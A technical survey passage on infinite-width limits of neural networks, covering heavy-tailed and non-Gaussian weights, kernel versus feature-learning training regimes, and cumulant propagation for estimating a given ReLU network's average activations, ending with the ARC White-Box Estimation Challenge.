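The covariance can also stay random because of how the weights are distributed. In Williams's example, the variance $\sigma_v^2$ of the output weights is random and is drawn once for the whole network. *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2021) extends this to every architecture that a tensor program covers. Conditional on $\sigma_v^2$, the master theorem gives a Gaussian process with kernel $\sigma_v^2\bar K$, where $\bar K$ is the kernel for $\sigma_v^2 = 1$. The limit is a mixture of these processes over the distribution of $\sigma_v^2$.

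If $\sigma_v^2$ has an inverse-gamma distribution with shape $a$ and scale $b$, the outputs follow a multivariate Student's t distribution with $2a$ degrees of freedom. For $a = b = 3$, $\sigma_v^2$ has mean 1.5 and variance 2.25, so each output has an excess kurtosis of 3 and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Only the overall scale is random, and the correlations between inputs are the same in every draw. Unlike a bottleneck, a random scale therefore does not let the model learn which inputs are similar. Without observation noise, the posterior mean is the same as for the Gaussian process, and only the uncertainty differs.

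One can instead give each hidden neuron its own random variance $\lambda_j$, which all its outgoing weights share. Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, show that the limit depends on what happens to the sum of the $\lambda_j$ as the width grows. Two of their examples have the same expected sum of 2:

- Each $\lambda_j$ is $2/n$ times an independent inverse-gamma variable with mean 1. By the law of large numbers the sum converges to 2, no single neuron matters, and the limit is the usual Gaussian process.
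- Each $\lambda_j$ is 1 with probability $2/n$ and 0 otherwise. The number of neurons that affect the output then has a Poisson distribution with mean 2 at any large width. The network behaves like one with a bottleneck of random width. For ReLU pre-activations of variance 1 the excess kurtosis is 9, slightly more than the 7.5 for exactly two neurons.

Weights can also be independent but have infinite variance. The ordinary central limit theorem then does not apply, and stable distributions take the place of the Gaussian. A symmetric distribution is stable with index $\alpha$ if the sum of $n$ independent copies, divided by $n^{1/\alpha}$, has the same distribution as a single copy. Index 2 gives the Gaussian, index 1 gives the Cauchy distribution, and every index below 2 gives infinite variance. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*,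 prove that a deep fully connected network with stable weights converges to a stable process, and compute its parameters layer by layer.

The weighted sum in each neuron is now

$$\frac{1}{n^{1/\alpha}}\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\,\phi(h_j),$$

a scaling that *Infinitely wide limits for deep Stable neural networks* (2023) sets out. Given the layer below, this sum is stable, and its scale depends on the average of $|\phi(h_j)|^\alpha$ over neurons. For a bounded activation function the average converges to a constant. For ReLU it grows like $\log n$, because a stable variable of index $\alpha < 2$ has no finite $\alpha$-th moment, so the sum needs an extra factor of $(\log n)^{-1/\alpha}$.

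Networks with stable weights also have limits that are mixtures of Gaussians. A stable weight can be written as $w_j = \sqrt{\lambda_j}\,g_j$, where $g_j$ is Gaussian and $\lambda_j$ is a positive random number with heavy tails. Given the $\lambda_j$, the output is Gaussian, but a few of the largest $\lambda_j$ dominate its variance at any width. Since the weights are independent, each output has its own $\lambda_j$, so different outputs are independent in the limit, unlike outputs after a bottleneck.

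Suppose every activation is $+1$ or $-1$. With standard Cauchy weights divided by $n$, the median absolute value is 1 for the output and 0.92 for the largest contribution from a single neuron, at any large width. With Gaussian weights of variance $1/n$, the largest contribution is about 0.11 at a width of 1000 and 0.005 at a width of one million. *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) credits Neal with observing this difference. Neal saw an advantage in heavy tails because they let individual neurons still represent "hidden features" in an infinitely wide network.

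*α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) extends the limit to other weight distributions with infinite variance. Such networks can serve as priors for reconstructing images with sharp edges. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) cites evidence that training by gradient descent can produce heavy-tailed weights.

### When the weight distribution does not matter

For most parameters, replacing the Gaussian with another distribution of the same mean and variance does not change the limit. *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* (Golikov and Yang, 2022) sorts parameters by how their size grows with the width. Matrix-like parameters, such as hidden weight matrices, grow in both dimensions, while vector-like parameters, such as bias vectors and the input weights, grow in one. Two initialisations have the same limit if they agree on the distribution of the vector-like parameters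 and on the mean and variance of the matrix-like ones.

A hidden neuron adds up $n$ small terms, one for each entry in its row of the weight matrix. By the central limit theorem, only the variance of the entries' distribution matters as $n$ grows. An input weight matrix has only $d$ entries per neuron, and $d$ stays fixed, so the full distribution of those entries can affect the pre-activations directly.

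In the earlier ReLU example with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, Gaussian input weights give a second-layer covariance of 0.318. Input weights of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability have the same variance but give a covariance of $2\times\frac14 = 0.5$, because the product of a neuron's two ReLU outputs is 1 when both pre-activations are positive, which has probability 1/4, and 0 otherwise. Drawing the hidden weights from $\pm\sqrt{2/n}$, which keeps their variance at $2/n$, would not change the limit.

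Golikov and Yang give a more extreme example, a network with one hidden layer, a single number as input, and an activation function that is 1 between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ and 0 elsewhere. When the input is 1, input weights of $\pm1$ make every activation zero, so the output is always zero. With Gaussian input weights, about 38% of the neurons are active and the output converges to a Gaussian of variance 0.38.

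The Gaussian condition on vector-like parameters is sufficient but not always necessary. If the input has many coordinates of similar size, each neuron's weighted sum is close to Gaussian even when the input weights are not. The output weights need not be Gaussian at initialisation either, since the output is a sum over $n$ neurons.

Gaussian conditioning cannot prove the result, because the distribution of a non-Gaussian matrix given some of its products has no convenient formula. Golikov and Yang instead move gradually from a Gaussian matrix $\tilde A$ to a non-Gaussian matrix $A$ with the same variance:

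$$A(t) = \tilde A\cos\frac{\pi t}{2} + A\sin\frac{\pi t}{2}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The variance of each entry is the same for all $t$, and each entry is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, so the leading terms in the rate of change of any average over neurons cancel. The remaining terms come from the third and higher moments of the entries. A third moment is of order $n^{-3/2}$, one entry affects the average by a term of order $1/n$, and there are $n^2$ entries, so the total is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The averages in the Gaussian and non-Gaussian networks therefore have the same limit.

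The theorem requires the entries of $A$ to have mean zero, variance $1/n$, and a $k$-th moment of order at most $n^{-k/2}$ for every $k$. Stable weights with index below 2 don't meet these conditions and can lead to a different limit. The theorem also requires infinitely differentiable functions, which excludes ReLU. A separate version for Lipschitz functions covers the Gaussian-process limit of ReLU networks, but not their gradients, because the derivative of ReLU jumps at zero. For deep fully connected networks, *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* cites a 2026 proof that also gives a rate of convergence with non-Gaussian weights.

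## Networks after training

The limits so far assume randomly drawn weights, which training changes. Some kinds of training leave the hidden layers' covariances at their initial values, so the covariance recursion still applies, but with other kinds a single gradient step makes the recursion wrong.

### What the Gaussian process describes

The Gaussian process describes the outputs of an untrained network, and it also describes Bayesian inference if the training set stays fixed while the width grows. Helias and colleagues connect the posterior, the distribution after updating on the data, to Langevin training, which adds random noise to gradient descent and runs until the weights reach an equilibrium distribution. In this infinite-width limit, the hidden representations do not depend on the training targets.

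The other is training the output weights alone, with the hidden layers left random. Let the output be $f(x) = v\cdot\phi(h(x))/\sqrt n$, and let $\chi$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on a training example $x_0$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $v$ by $-\eta\chi\,\phi(h(x_0))/\sqrt n$, so the output at any input $x$ changes by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\chi\cdot\frac1n\,\phi(h(x_0))\cdot\phi(h(x)).$$

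When only the output weights are trained, the empirical covariance of the last hidden layer stays the same throughout training, and its infinite-width limit comes from the recursion. If the pre-activations at two inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, their ReLU activations have an average square of 0.5 and an average product of 0.159. A gradient step on one input that raises the output there by 1 therefore raises the output at the other by 0.318. With a squared loss, training to convergence from random output weights gives a draw from the noise-free Gaussian-process posterior in this limit.

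### What a gradient step does to a hidden matrix

Now train every layer. Let $h^2 = W\phi(h^1)$ be the second layer's pre-activations, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $h^2$. One step on one example changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\chi\; g\,\phi(h^1)^\top,$$

which has rank 1. After $t$ such steps, the trained matrix is the random one plus a matrix of rank at most $t$. The added part depends on the random part, because $g$ contains $\phi'(h^2)$ and $h^2$ is itself a product with $W$. The recursion needs a matrix that is independent of the activations it multiplies, and the trained matrix is not.

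The update can be tiny in every entry, like the shift that Gaussian conditioning gives a matrix's entries, and still matter when it multiplies a vector that overlaps with $\phi(h^1)$.

At width $n = 10{,}000$, a random matrix with entries of variance $1/n$ has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 100, but a spectral norm (the largest factor by which it stretches any vector) of about 2. For a rank-1 update with entries of typical size 0.0001, both norms are about 1. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm stays bounded for updates as the width grows, at any fixed time in training, including under optimisers such as Adam that transform the gradient entry by entry.

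### One training step as a tensor program

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, observed that a whole training run is also a tensor program. Take a network with one hidden layer and a single number $x$ as input,

$$f(x) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n v_j\,\phi(u_jx),$$

where $u$ and $v$ have independent standard Gaussian entries. After scaling the learning rate to suit the width, one step on the example $(x_0,y_0)$ gives

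$$u' = u - \eta\chi\,x_0\;v\odot\phi'(ux_0), \qquad v' = v - \eta\chi\,\phi(ux_0).$$

Each line applies a function neuron by neuron or averages over neurons. $\chi$ is a scalar in the extended language and converges to a constant. The master theorem therefore gives the output after the step, and we can append further steps in the same way.

For example, let $\phi(t) = t^2$, $x_0 = y_0 = 1$ and $\eta = 1/8$, with loss $\frac12(f-y)^2$. The initial output tends to 0, so $\chi$ tends to $-1$ and the step gives

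$$u' = u\Big(1+\frac v4\Big), \qquad v' = v + \frac{u^2}{8}.$$

The entries of $u'$ have variance 1.0625 and excess kurtosis 0.69, so they are not Gaussian. The average squared activation rises from 3 to 4.16, whereas a covariance recursion that used the new variance but assumed Gaussian entries would give 3.39. The output at $x_0$ moves from 0 to 0.898, and in the infinite-width limit it has this value for every random initialisation.

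With a hidden matrix $W$ between two layers, the program never has to store the updated matrix. If $h^{1\prime}$ is the new first-layer pre-activation vector, the second layer computes

$$h^{2\prime} = W\phi(h^{1\prime}) - \eta\chi\,\tilde g\;\frac{\phi(h^1)\cdot\phi(h^{1\prime})}{n},$$

where $W$ is still the original random matrix and $\tilde g = ng$. The last fraction is a scalar that converges to a constant. Since the first layer's update used $W^\top$, the product $W\phi(h^{1\prime})$ also carries the transpose correction. In a linear network with two hidden layers, $x_0 = y_0 = 1$ and $\eta = 1/3$, the output is 1 after one step, with each of the three layers contributing a third. Treating $W^\top$ as an independent matrix would lose the first layer's share and give 2/3.

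Yang and Hu compared such limits with networks of width 1024 and 4096, using 100 random initialisations for each width, and found agreement. They could do this only for a few training steps, because each step nests the activation function inside itself again. Even for a quadratic activation, the limit requires expectations of polynomials whose degree grows exponentially with the number of steps. Linear networks with one hidden layer avoid this, because when the input and output are single numbers, four numbers updated at each step describe the entire limit.

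### Kernel limits and feature-learning limits

In the example above, the output layer divides by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. This choice and the learning rates determine whether the hidden covariances change during training. The three scalings below are for a network with at least two hidden layers and start with the same input and hidden weights. Their learning rates apply to the weights as they act in the network, after any multiplier.

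| Scaling | Variance of output weights | Learning rate: input, hidden, output | Change in last-layer activations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with rate $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$, $1/n$, $1/n$ | order $1/\sqrt n$ | kernel |
| Neural tangent | $1/n$ | $1$, $1/n$, $1/n$ | order $1/\sqrt n$ | kernel |
| Maximal update | $1/n^2$ | $n$, $1$, $1/n$ | order 1 | feature learning |

Under the first two scalings, each activation moves by about $1/\sqrt n$ in the direction set by its own output weight, which is also of size $1/\sqrt n$. The $n$ products add up to a change of order 1 in the output, while the average product of activations on two inputs stays at its initial value in the limit. The network then follows

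$$f_{t+1}(x) = f_t(x) - \eta\,K(x,x_t)\,\chi_t,$$

where $K$ is the neural tangent kernel at initialisation. In this regime, the covariance recursion remains correct for every hidden layer after any fixed number of steps.

The maximal update scaling makes the output weights smaller and compensates with larger learning rates in the layers below. Training then changes the activations in every layer by an amount of order 1, and each layer's covariance after training depends on the training data.

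Yang and Hu give a general criterion. Suppose the output weights start with size $n^{-s}$ and have learning rate $n^{-k_{\rm out}}$, while layer $l$ has learning rate $n^{-k_l}$, with $l = 1$ for the input layer. The last-layer activations change by an amount of order $n^{-r}$, where

$$r = \min(s,\,k_{\rm out}) + \min(k_1+1,\,k_2,\dots,k_L) - 1.$$

The first minimum gives the size of the gradient that reaches the hidden layers. The input layer has an extra 1 because its weighted sums have $d$ terms rather than $n$. If $r$ is negative, the activations blow up. Yang and Hu prove that any scaling whose outputs change during training without blowing up either learns features ($r = 0$) or follows a fixed kernel ($r > 0$), but not both.

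Feature learning also rules out a Gaussian process at the output. The stability conditions include $s + r \ge 1$, so $s \ge 1$ when $r = 0$. The initial output is then a sum of $n$ terms of size at most $1/n$, and its variance goes to zero. The limit is therefore one deterministic function at every stage of training, so no distribution over functions remains to serve as a Bayesian prior.

The theorem assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. Some linear networks are exceptions. For example, training only the first layer of a linear network with one hidden layer changes its features, but its outputs still follow a fixed kernel.

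In the kernel limit, pretraining a network on a different task doesn't help if the user then replaces the output layer, because the features are effectively random. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word so that related words have similar vectors, using linear networks with one hidden layer. The feature-learning limit outperformed both the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they widened.

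Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, find that at the largest stable learning rate, standard scaling gives feature learning under Adam but a kernel limit under plain gradient descent. On its first step, Adam essentially replaces each gradient entry by its sign, so its updates do not shrink when gradients do. With learning rate $1/n$, every hidden weight moves by about $1/n$, and the $n$ aligned changes in a row shift the neuron's weighted sum by order 1. Yang and Littwin also prove the same division into two regimes for Adam and similar optimisers, although in the regime without feature learning the update is no longer linear in the error. Their proof needed a new tensor-program instruction that applies a function to every entry of an outer product.

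### How Gaussian trained weights are

In *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025) trained 1000 networks on MNIST from independent random starts, using Adam with learning rate 0.01 for 50 passes over the data. Each network had three hidden layers of 10 neurons, and the average accuracy across networks was 0.89. For each of three $10\times10$ weight matrices, they computed 13 quantities, such as the sum of all squared weights, and averaged them over the networks.

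Before training, these averages differed from the values for independent Gaussian weights by 1.06 standard errors on average. After training, the average difference was 64 standard errors, rising from 25 in the first matrix to 110 in the third. The sum of squared weights grew from 10 to 14, 19 and 27 in the three matrices. Independent Gaussian weights of the original variance therefore describe these trained networks poorly.

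A more flexible Gaussian, with 13 parameters that allow nonzero means and correlations between weights, did better. Hirst and Ramgoolam fitted it to the same averages and used it to predict 39 further quantities involving products of three or four weights. After training, every prediction was well within one standard deviation of the measured value. But that standard deviation measures variation between individual networks and equals about 32 standard errors of the average, so the second test is far more lenient than the first. Both tests also examine one matrix at a time, so they cannot detect dependence between a matrix and the layers around it. This dependence invalidates the recursion even if each trained matrix is perfectly Gaussian.

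A further experiment used networks with two hidden layers and widths of 10, 40, 160 and 640, all trained with the same settings. As the width grew, accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.98 and the trained weights moved further from the initial Gaussian. At the larger widths, they were still moving after 50 passes. The 13-parameter Gaussian also fitted worse as the width grew, mainly because it mispredicted the sums of the third and fourth powers of the weights.

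In this experiment, widening the network without rescaling its training did not keep the weights near their Gaussian start. This does not contradict the theorems about wide networks, which adjust the learning rate to the width. Here the learning rate stayed at 0.01, and an Adam step moves a weight by roughly that amount. The initial weights have standard deviation 0.32 at width 10 and 0.04 at width 640, so a single step is about 3% of a typical weight in the narrow network and 25% in the wide one. Training also ran for about 30,000 steps, a number far larger than any of the widths.

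### Datasets as large as the width

The master theorem also keeps the number of inputs, $P$, fixed while the width grows. In practice, however, a layer's width and the size of the training set are usually comparable, as Ariosto (2024) points out in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*.

When the number of inputs $P$ is comparable to the width $n$, the empirical covariance matrix can be far from its limit even if each entry is close. Suppose the activations are Gaussian and the limiting covariance matrix of $P = 2500$ inputs is the identity. At width $n = 10{,}000$, each entry of the empirical matrix is off by about 0.01, but its eigenvalues range from about 0.25 to 2.25 instead of all being 1. If $P$ exceeds $n$, the empirical matrix is singular. Bayesian prediction uses the inverse of this matrix, so these errors matter even when the hidden weights are random.

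The training targets can also influence the hidden layer if the number of training examples $P$ is large enough relative to the width $n$. In Bayesian inference, the evidence in the data grows with $P$, while any given change in the layer's covariance becomes less probable under the prior as $n$ grows. For a fixed dataset, the covariance therefore stays at its prior value in the limit of infinite width.

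A linear hidden layer with one output shows how the targets enter. Let $K$ be the infinite-width covariance matrix of the training inputs and $y$ the vector of targets, with no observation noise. To first order in $1/n$, the posterior mean of the empirical covariance matrix is

$$K + \frac{1}{n}\big(y\,y^\top - K\big).$$

The correction makes inputs with similar targets more alike. At width $n = 1000$, with targets of $\pm1$ and $K$ equal to the identity, it changes each entry of $K$ by at most 0.001. But the changes all align with $y$, so with $P$ examples the variance of the features in that direction rises by $(P-1)/n$. That is about 1% for 10 examples and 100% for 1000, where the first-order formula is no longer reliable.

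We can also describe the correction as a rescaling of the kernel. Given its output weights $v$, the linear network is exactly a Gaussian process with kernel $sK$, where $s = |v|^2/n$ is close to 1 before it sees data. Afterwards, for large $n$ and $P$, the density of $s$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big[\frac n2(\ln s - s) - \frac P2\Big(\ln s + \frac As\Big)\Big], \qquad A = \frac{y^\top K^{-1}y}{P},$$

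where $A$ is 1 if the targets are as large as the prior predicts. The most probable value satisfies

$$1 - s = \frac Pn\Big(1 - \frac As\Big).$$

If $A = 4$, then $s$ is 1.03 when $P/n = 0.01$, 1.23 when it is 0.1, and 2 when $P = n$. As with a random variance for the output weights, this affects the uncertainty of noise-free predictions but not their mean.

Both descriptions appear in work on this regime, in which $P$ and $n$ grow in proportion. Helias and colleagues report that in deep linear networks the kernel behaves as if only its overall scale had changed. Their notes relate this to a second approach, in which the kernel can adapt more flexibly to the targets. Ariosto derives a closed formula for the error on new data of finite-width networks with one hidden layer, and links deep networks in this regime to Student's t-processes, which are Gaussian processes with a random overall scale.

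## One given network with random inputs

The covariance recursion describes how outputs vary when the weights are redrawn. For a given network with known weights and random inputs, we might instead ask what its average output is and how often it crosses some threshold.

Wu and colleagues study the average output of a ReLU network without biases. The input, every hidden layer and the output all have $n$ entries, the weights have variance $2/n$, and the input $X$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. The usual way to estimate the average is to run the network on $N$ random inputs and average the outputs. The squared error is typically $v/N$, where $v$ is the variance of the output over inputs. All errors below are squared errors divided by $v$, so sampling with $N$ inputs has error $1/N$.

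### Why the Gaussian-process limit does not answer the question

In the Gaussian-process limit, the output at any fixed input has mean zero over random networks, so the limit's estimate of a given network's average output over random inputs is zero. This estimate is poor because the square of that average, averaged over networks, equals the covariance of the outputs at two independent inputs. Two independent inputs with many coordinates are nearly orthogonal, and for orthogonal inputs the recursion gave a correlation of 0.605 at layer 4. One more step gives 0.681 at layer 5, the output of a network with four hidden layers.

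About 68% of the mean squared output comes from the network's own average over inputs, and 32% from variation across inputs. Guessing zero for this average has a mean squared error of $0.681/0.319 = 2.1$ times the variance across inputs, while using the output on one random input has an error of 1 times that variance. The recursion gives the typical size of the average but not its value for a particular network, because it averages over the weights.

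A researcher on the project who knows Yang's work on tensor programs describes such results as a strong guide to intuition, but says they address a different question. The researcher also sees the Gaussian limit of recurrent networks as a reason not to study those networks next, because trained networks lack this property and a useful method will have to work without it.

### Covariance propagation

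The simplest useful algorithm tracks the neurons' mean vector $\mu$ and $n \times n$ covariance matrix $C$ over random inputs through the network. It starts with the input's mean and covariance, $\mu = 0$ and $C = I$, and alternates between two steps.

1. *Weight matrix.* Multiplying by $W$ turns $\mu$ into $W\mu$ and $C$ into $WCW^\top$. This is exact for any distribution.
2. *Activation function.* Treat the pre-activations as jointly Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$. The new mean of neuron $i$ is $\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y_i)]$, where $Y_i$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $C_{ii}$. The new covariances come from a Hermite series like the one for the recursion:

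$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Y_i),\phi(Y_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^\infty a_k^{(i)}\,a_k^{(j)}\,\rho_{ij}^k, \qquad a_k^{(i)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\mu_i + \sqrt{C_{ii}}\,X)\,h_k(X)\big].$$

Here $X$ is a scalar standard Gaussian variable and $\rho_{ij} = C_{ij}/\sqrt{C_{ii}C_{jj}}$. The series starts at $k = 1$ because the $k = 0$ term is the product of the two means, which the covariance subtracts. Wu and colleagues credit this formula to a 2024 paper by Wright, Nakahira and Moura, and trace the general approach to Frey and Hinton's 1999 work.

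The activations from the second step are not Gaussian. For ReLU, about half of them are exactly zero on a given input. The algorithm keeps only their mean and covariance, passes these through the next weight matrix, and again treats the new pre-activations as Gaussian. This is reasonable in a wide network because each pre-activation is a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms. With one hidden layer the method is exact, since the first layer's pre-activations are linear functions of a Gaussian input.

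For off-diagonal entries, Wu and colleagues keep only the $k = 1$ term, which equals $C_{ij}$ times the product of the two activation functions' average slopes. For ReLU, the average slope of a neuron is the probability that it is active.

### One ReLU step for two neurons

Suppose two neurons receive two independent standard Gaussian inputs through the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

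Both pre-activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. After ReLU each neuron has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.399$ and variance $0.5 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$. The series for the covariance is

$$\frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \frac{\rho^4}{48\pi} + \cdots = 0.150 + 0.029 + 0.001 + \cdots = 0.180.$$

The $k = 1$ term alone gives 0.150, which is 16% too low. But in a random layer of width 256, two neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.06, and dropping the later terms then changes the result by only about 2%.

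A neuron in the next layer might compute the difference of the two activations. This difference has mean 0 and variance $2 \times 0.341 - 2 \times 0.180 = 0.322$, both exact. The next ReLU outputs the positive part of the difference, so we need the mean of that part. The Gaussian assumption gives $0.399\sqrt{0.322} = 0.227$, which is 27% above the true value of 0.178. The difference is far from Gaussian because it is zero on the 35% of inputs for which both neurons are off. The error is much smaller when hundreds of neurons, rather than two, feed into each sum.

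### Tracking higher cumulants

One can improve on a Gaussian approximation by also tracking the third and higher cumulants. *Cumulant propagation* tracks all cumulants up to a chosen order $K$. A weight matrix multiplies the table of $k$-th cumulants once along each of the table's $k$ indices. For the activation function, Wu and colleagues generalise the Hermite formula to a sum over diagrams, each of which describes one way of combining the incoming cumulants. Covariance propagation is the case $K = 2$. For $K = 1$, the algorithm tracks the $n$ means and a single average variance.

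For a random network of fixed depth, the squared error is of order $1/n^K$. The first two cases show where this comes from.

With $K = 1$, the algorithm omits the covariances between neurons, which are of order $1/\sqrt n$ and have random signs. These covariances contribute the sum of $W_{ij}W_{ik}C_{jk}$ over about $n^2$ pairs to the variance of a pre-activation in the next layer. Each term is of order $n^{-3/2}$, so with random signs the sum is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Omitting it gives a squared error of order $1/n$ in the variance.

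With $K = 2$, the algorithm ignores third cumulants. The third cumulant of pre-activation $i$ includes the sum over neurons $j$ of $W_{ij}^3$ times the third cumulant of neuron $j$. This sum has $n$ terms of order $n^{-3/2}$ with random signs, so it is of order $1/n$. The terms that involve several neurons are of the same order, so the squared error is of order $1/n^2$.

### Repeated neurons and power cumulants

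Setting $i = j$ in the covariance formula gives the variances. The naive algorithm would truncate the series in the same way for both, but the truncation is accurate only for distinct neurons. A neuron has correlation 1 with itself, so the later terms of the series do not shrink as the network widens. For a ReLU neuron with pre-activation variance 1, the $k = 1$ term alone gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27% too low at any width.

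This error does not average out in the next layer, because the variance of each pre-activation there is mostly a sum of these variances with positive weights $W_{ij}^2$. The next layer's variances therefore all come out about 27% too low, which makes the estimated mean activation 14% too low for a neuron whose pre-activation has mean zero. The same problem affects any higher cumulant in which a neuron's index appears more than once.

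The remedy is to expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For a variance, this means computing $\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y_i)^2]$ as a one-dimensional integral and subtracting the squared mean, which is exact for a Gaussian pre-activation. For a third cumulant with a repeated index, write $\kappa$ for a cumulant and $y_i = \phi(Y_i)$. Then

$$\kappa[y_i, y_i, y_j] = \mathrm{Cov}[y_i^2, y_j] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y_i]\,\mathrm{Cov}[y_i,y_j],$$

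and the covariance of $y_i^2$ with $y_j$ involves two distinct neurons, so its series converges quickly again. Wu and colleagues call cumulants of such powers power cumulants.

They also found that an odd $K$ requires one extra number, the sum of the cumulants of order $K+1$ whose indices occur in equal pairs. For $K = 1$ this is the sum of the variances, which gives the single average variance that the algorithm tracks. When they removed both corrections from their code, the error for networks with four hidden layers stopped falling with width, as their analysis predicted. With the corrections, it fell like $1/n^K$ at large widths.

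### The theorems and the comparison with sampling

Running the network on one input takes about $n^2$ operations per layer, so sampling reaches a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of cumulant propagation reaches the same error in time of the same order at fixed depth. A version that stores the cumulants in factorised form takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided $\varepsilon^2$ is of order $1/n^2$ or smaller.

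The factor of $n$ between these versions comes from the size of the tables. The cumulants of order $K$ fill a table with $n^K$ entries, and multiplying it by the weights takes time of order $n^{K+1}$. For $K \ge 3$ the factorised form is smaller by a factor of $n$ and takes time of order $n^K$. If the target error lies just below $1/n^K$, the algorithm must move up to order $K+1$, which takes time of order $n^{K+1}$, or about $n/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem covers this worst case, assuming polynomial activation functions and errors that shrink no faster than some power of $1/n$.

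The experiments use ReLU networks, with $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) random inputs per network to establish the correct answer. At width 256:

| Hidden layers | Factorised cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | more accurate by a factor of about 1000 |
| 4 | more accurate by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | less accurate once $K$ reaches 4 |

These comparisons hold the number of arithmetic operations equal. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with four hidden layers, the best versions sometimes needed fewer than a hundredth as many operations as sampling for the same error. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised their code for the hardware. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling only by a factor of 1 to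 10. Results for tanh and GELU networks were similar to those for ReLU.

### Rare events

Sampling is weakest at estimating small probabilities. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the last ReLU of a four-layer network with a function that equals 1 when the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output of a neuron is then the probability that its pre-activation exceeds 3.

This probability depends strongly on the particular weights. In the wide limit, a pre-activation in the fourth layer has variance 2 over random weights and inputs together, and exceeds 3 with probability 0.017. For one given neuron, the standard deviation over inputs is only 0.89, around an average that differs from neuron to neuron and is typically about 1 in absolute value. The probability of exceeding 3 is then 0.0004 if the average is 0, and 0.000003 if it is $-1$.

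Third-order cumulant propagation at width 256 used as many operations as sampling with 5695 inputs. For probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/5695$, or about two in a million, its typical relative error was under 30%. At such probabilities, sampling has a typical relative error of about 1000% with 5695 inputs and would need about six million to reach 30%. The algorithm outperformed every alternative that Wu and colleagues tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than $1/5695$.

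### The dependence on depth

The theorems treat the number of hidden layers $L$ as a constant. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most $c_K(L/n)^K$, where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. Their measurements at width 256, with up to 12 hidden layers, roughly follow the predicted power of $L$. The error of sampling in these units is $1/N$ at any depth.

A rough calculation shows what the conjecture implies. The factorised algorithm takes about $L^2n^K$ operations for $K \ge 3$, and one run of the network takes about $Ln^2$, so the same budget pays for $N = Ln^{K-2}$ samples. Ignoring constants, the error of sampling divided by that of cumulant propagation is

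$$\frac{1/(Ln^{K-2})}{(L/n)^K} = \frac{n^2}{L^{K+1}}.$$

At width 256 and $K = 4$ this is 2048 for two hidden layers, 64 for four and 2 for eight, which roughly matches the measured results. For 32 hidden layers it is 1/16 at $K = 3$ and 1/512 at $K = 4$, so higher orders make matters worse.

If depth grows in proportion to width, $L/n$ does not shrink, so the bound no longer improves as the network widens. The same ratio controls the fluctuations over random weights. Matching sampling is an open problem in this regime, and also in a narrow network when the required error goes to zero. Wu and colleagues believe that an algorithm exists whose error does not grow with depth, but they have not found one.

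### The estimation contest

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest, run with the platform AIcrowd, to find better algorithms. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate its average activations within a fixed number of operations. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers concede that their own methods break down as depth grows. They allow any method, including sampling, but strongly expect the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely.

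The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 and set a budget of 272 billion operations, enough to run each network on roughly 65,000 inputs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers changed the network to width 1024 and depth 16 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. By the rough formula above, third-order propagation would then have an advantage of about 16, and fourth-order propagation would have none. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

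*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), a Phase 1 entry, combined covariance propagation with a compressed table of third cumulants and corrections learned from 499,000 random networks. Its error was about four times that of quasi-Monte Carlo with the same number of operations. Carrying the full table of third cumulants through all 32 layers would have required 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire compute budget. When Pepper inserted the true means and covariances at every layer, the error fell to about a fifth of that of quasi-Monte Carlo, so the method was limited mainly by errors that built up in the means and covariances it tracked.

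The Phase 1 result is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee an advantage only at large width for each fixed depth. But it shows that the centre's expectation about the best methods has not yet come true for networks with a depth-to-width ratio of 1/8.

### Why the centre wants to beat sampling

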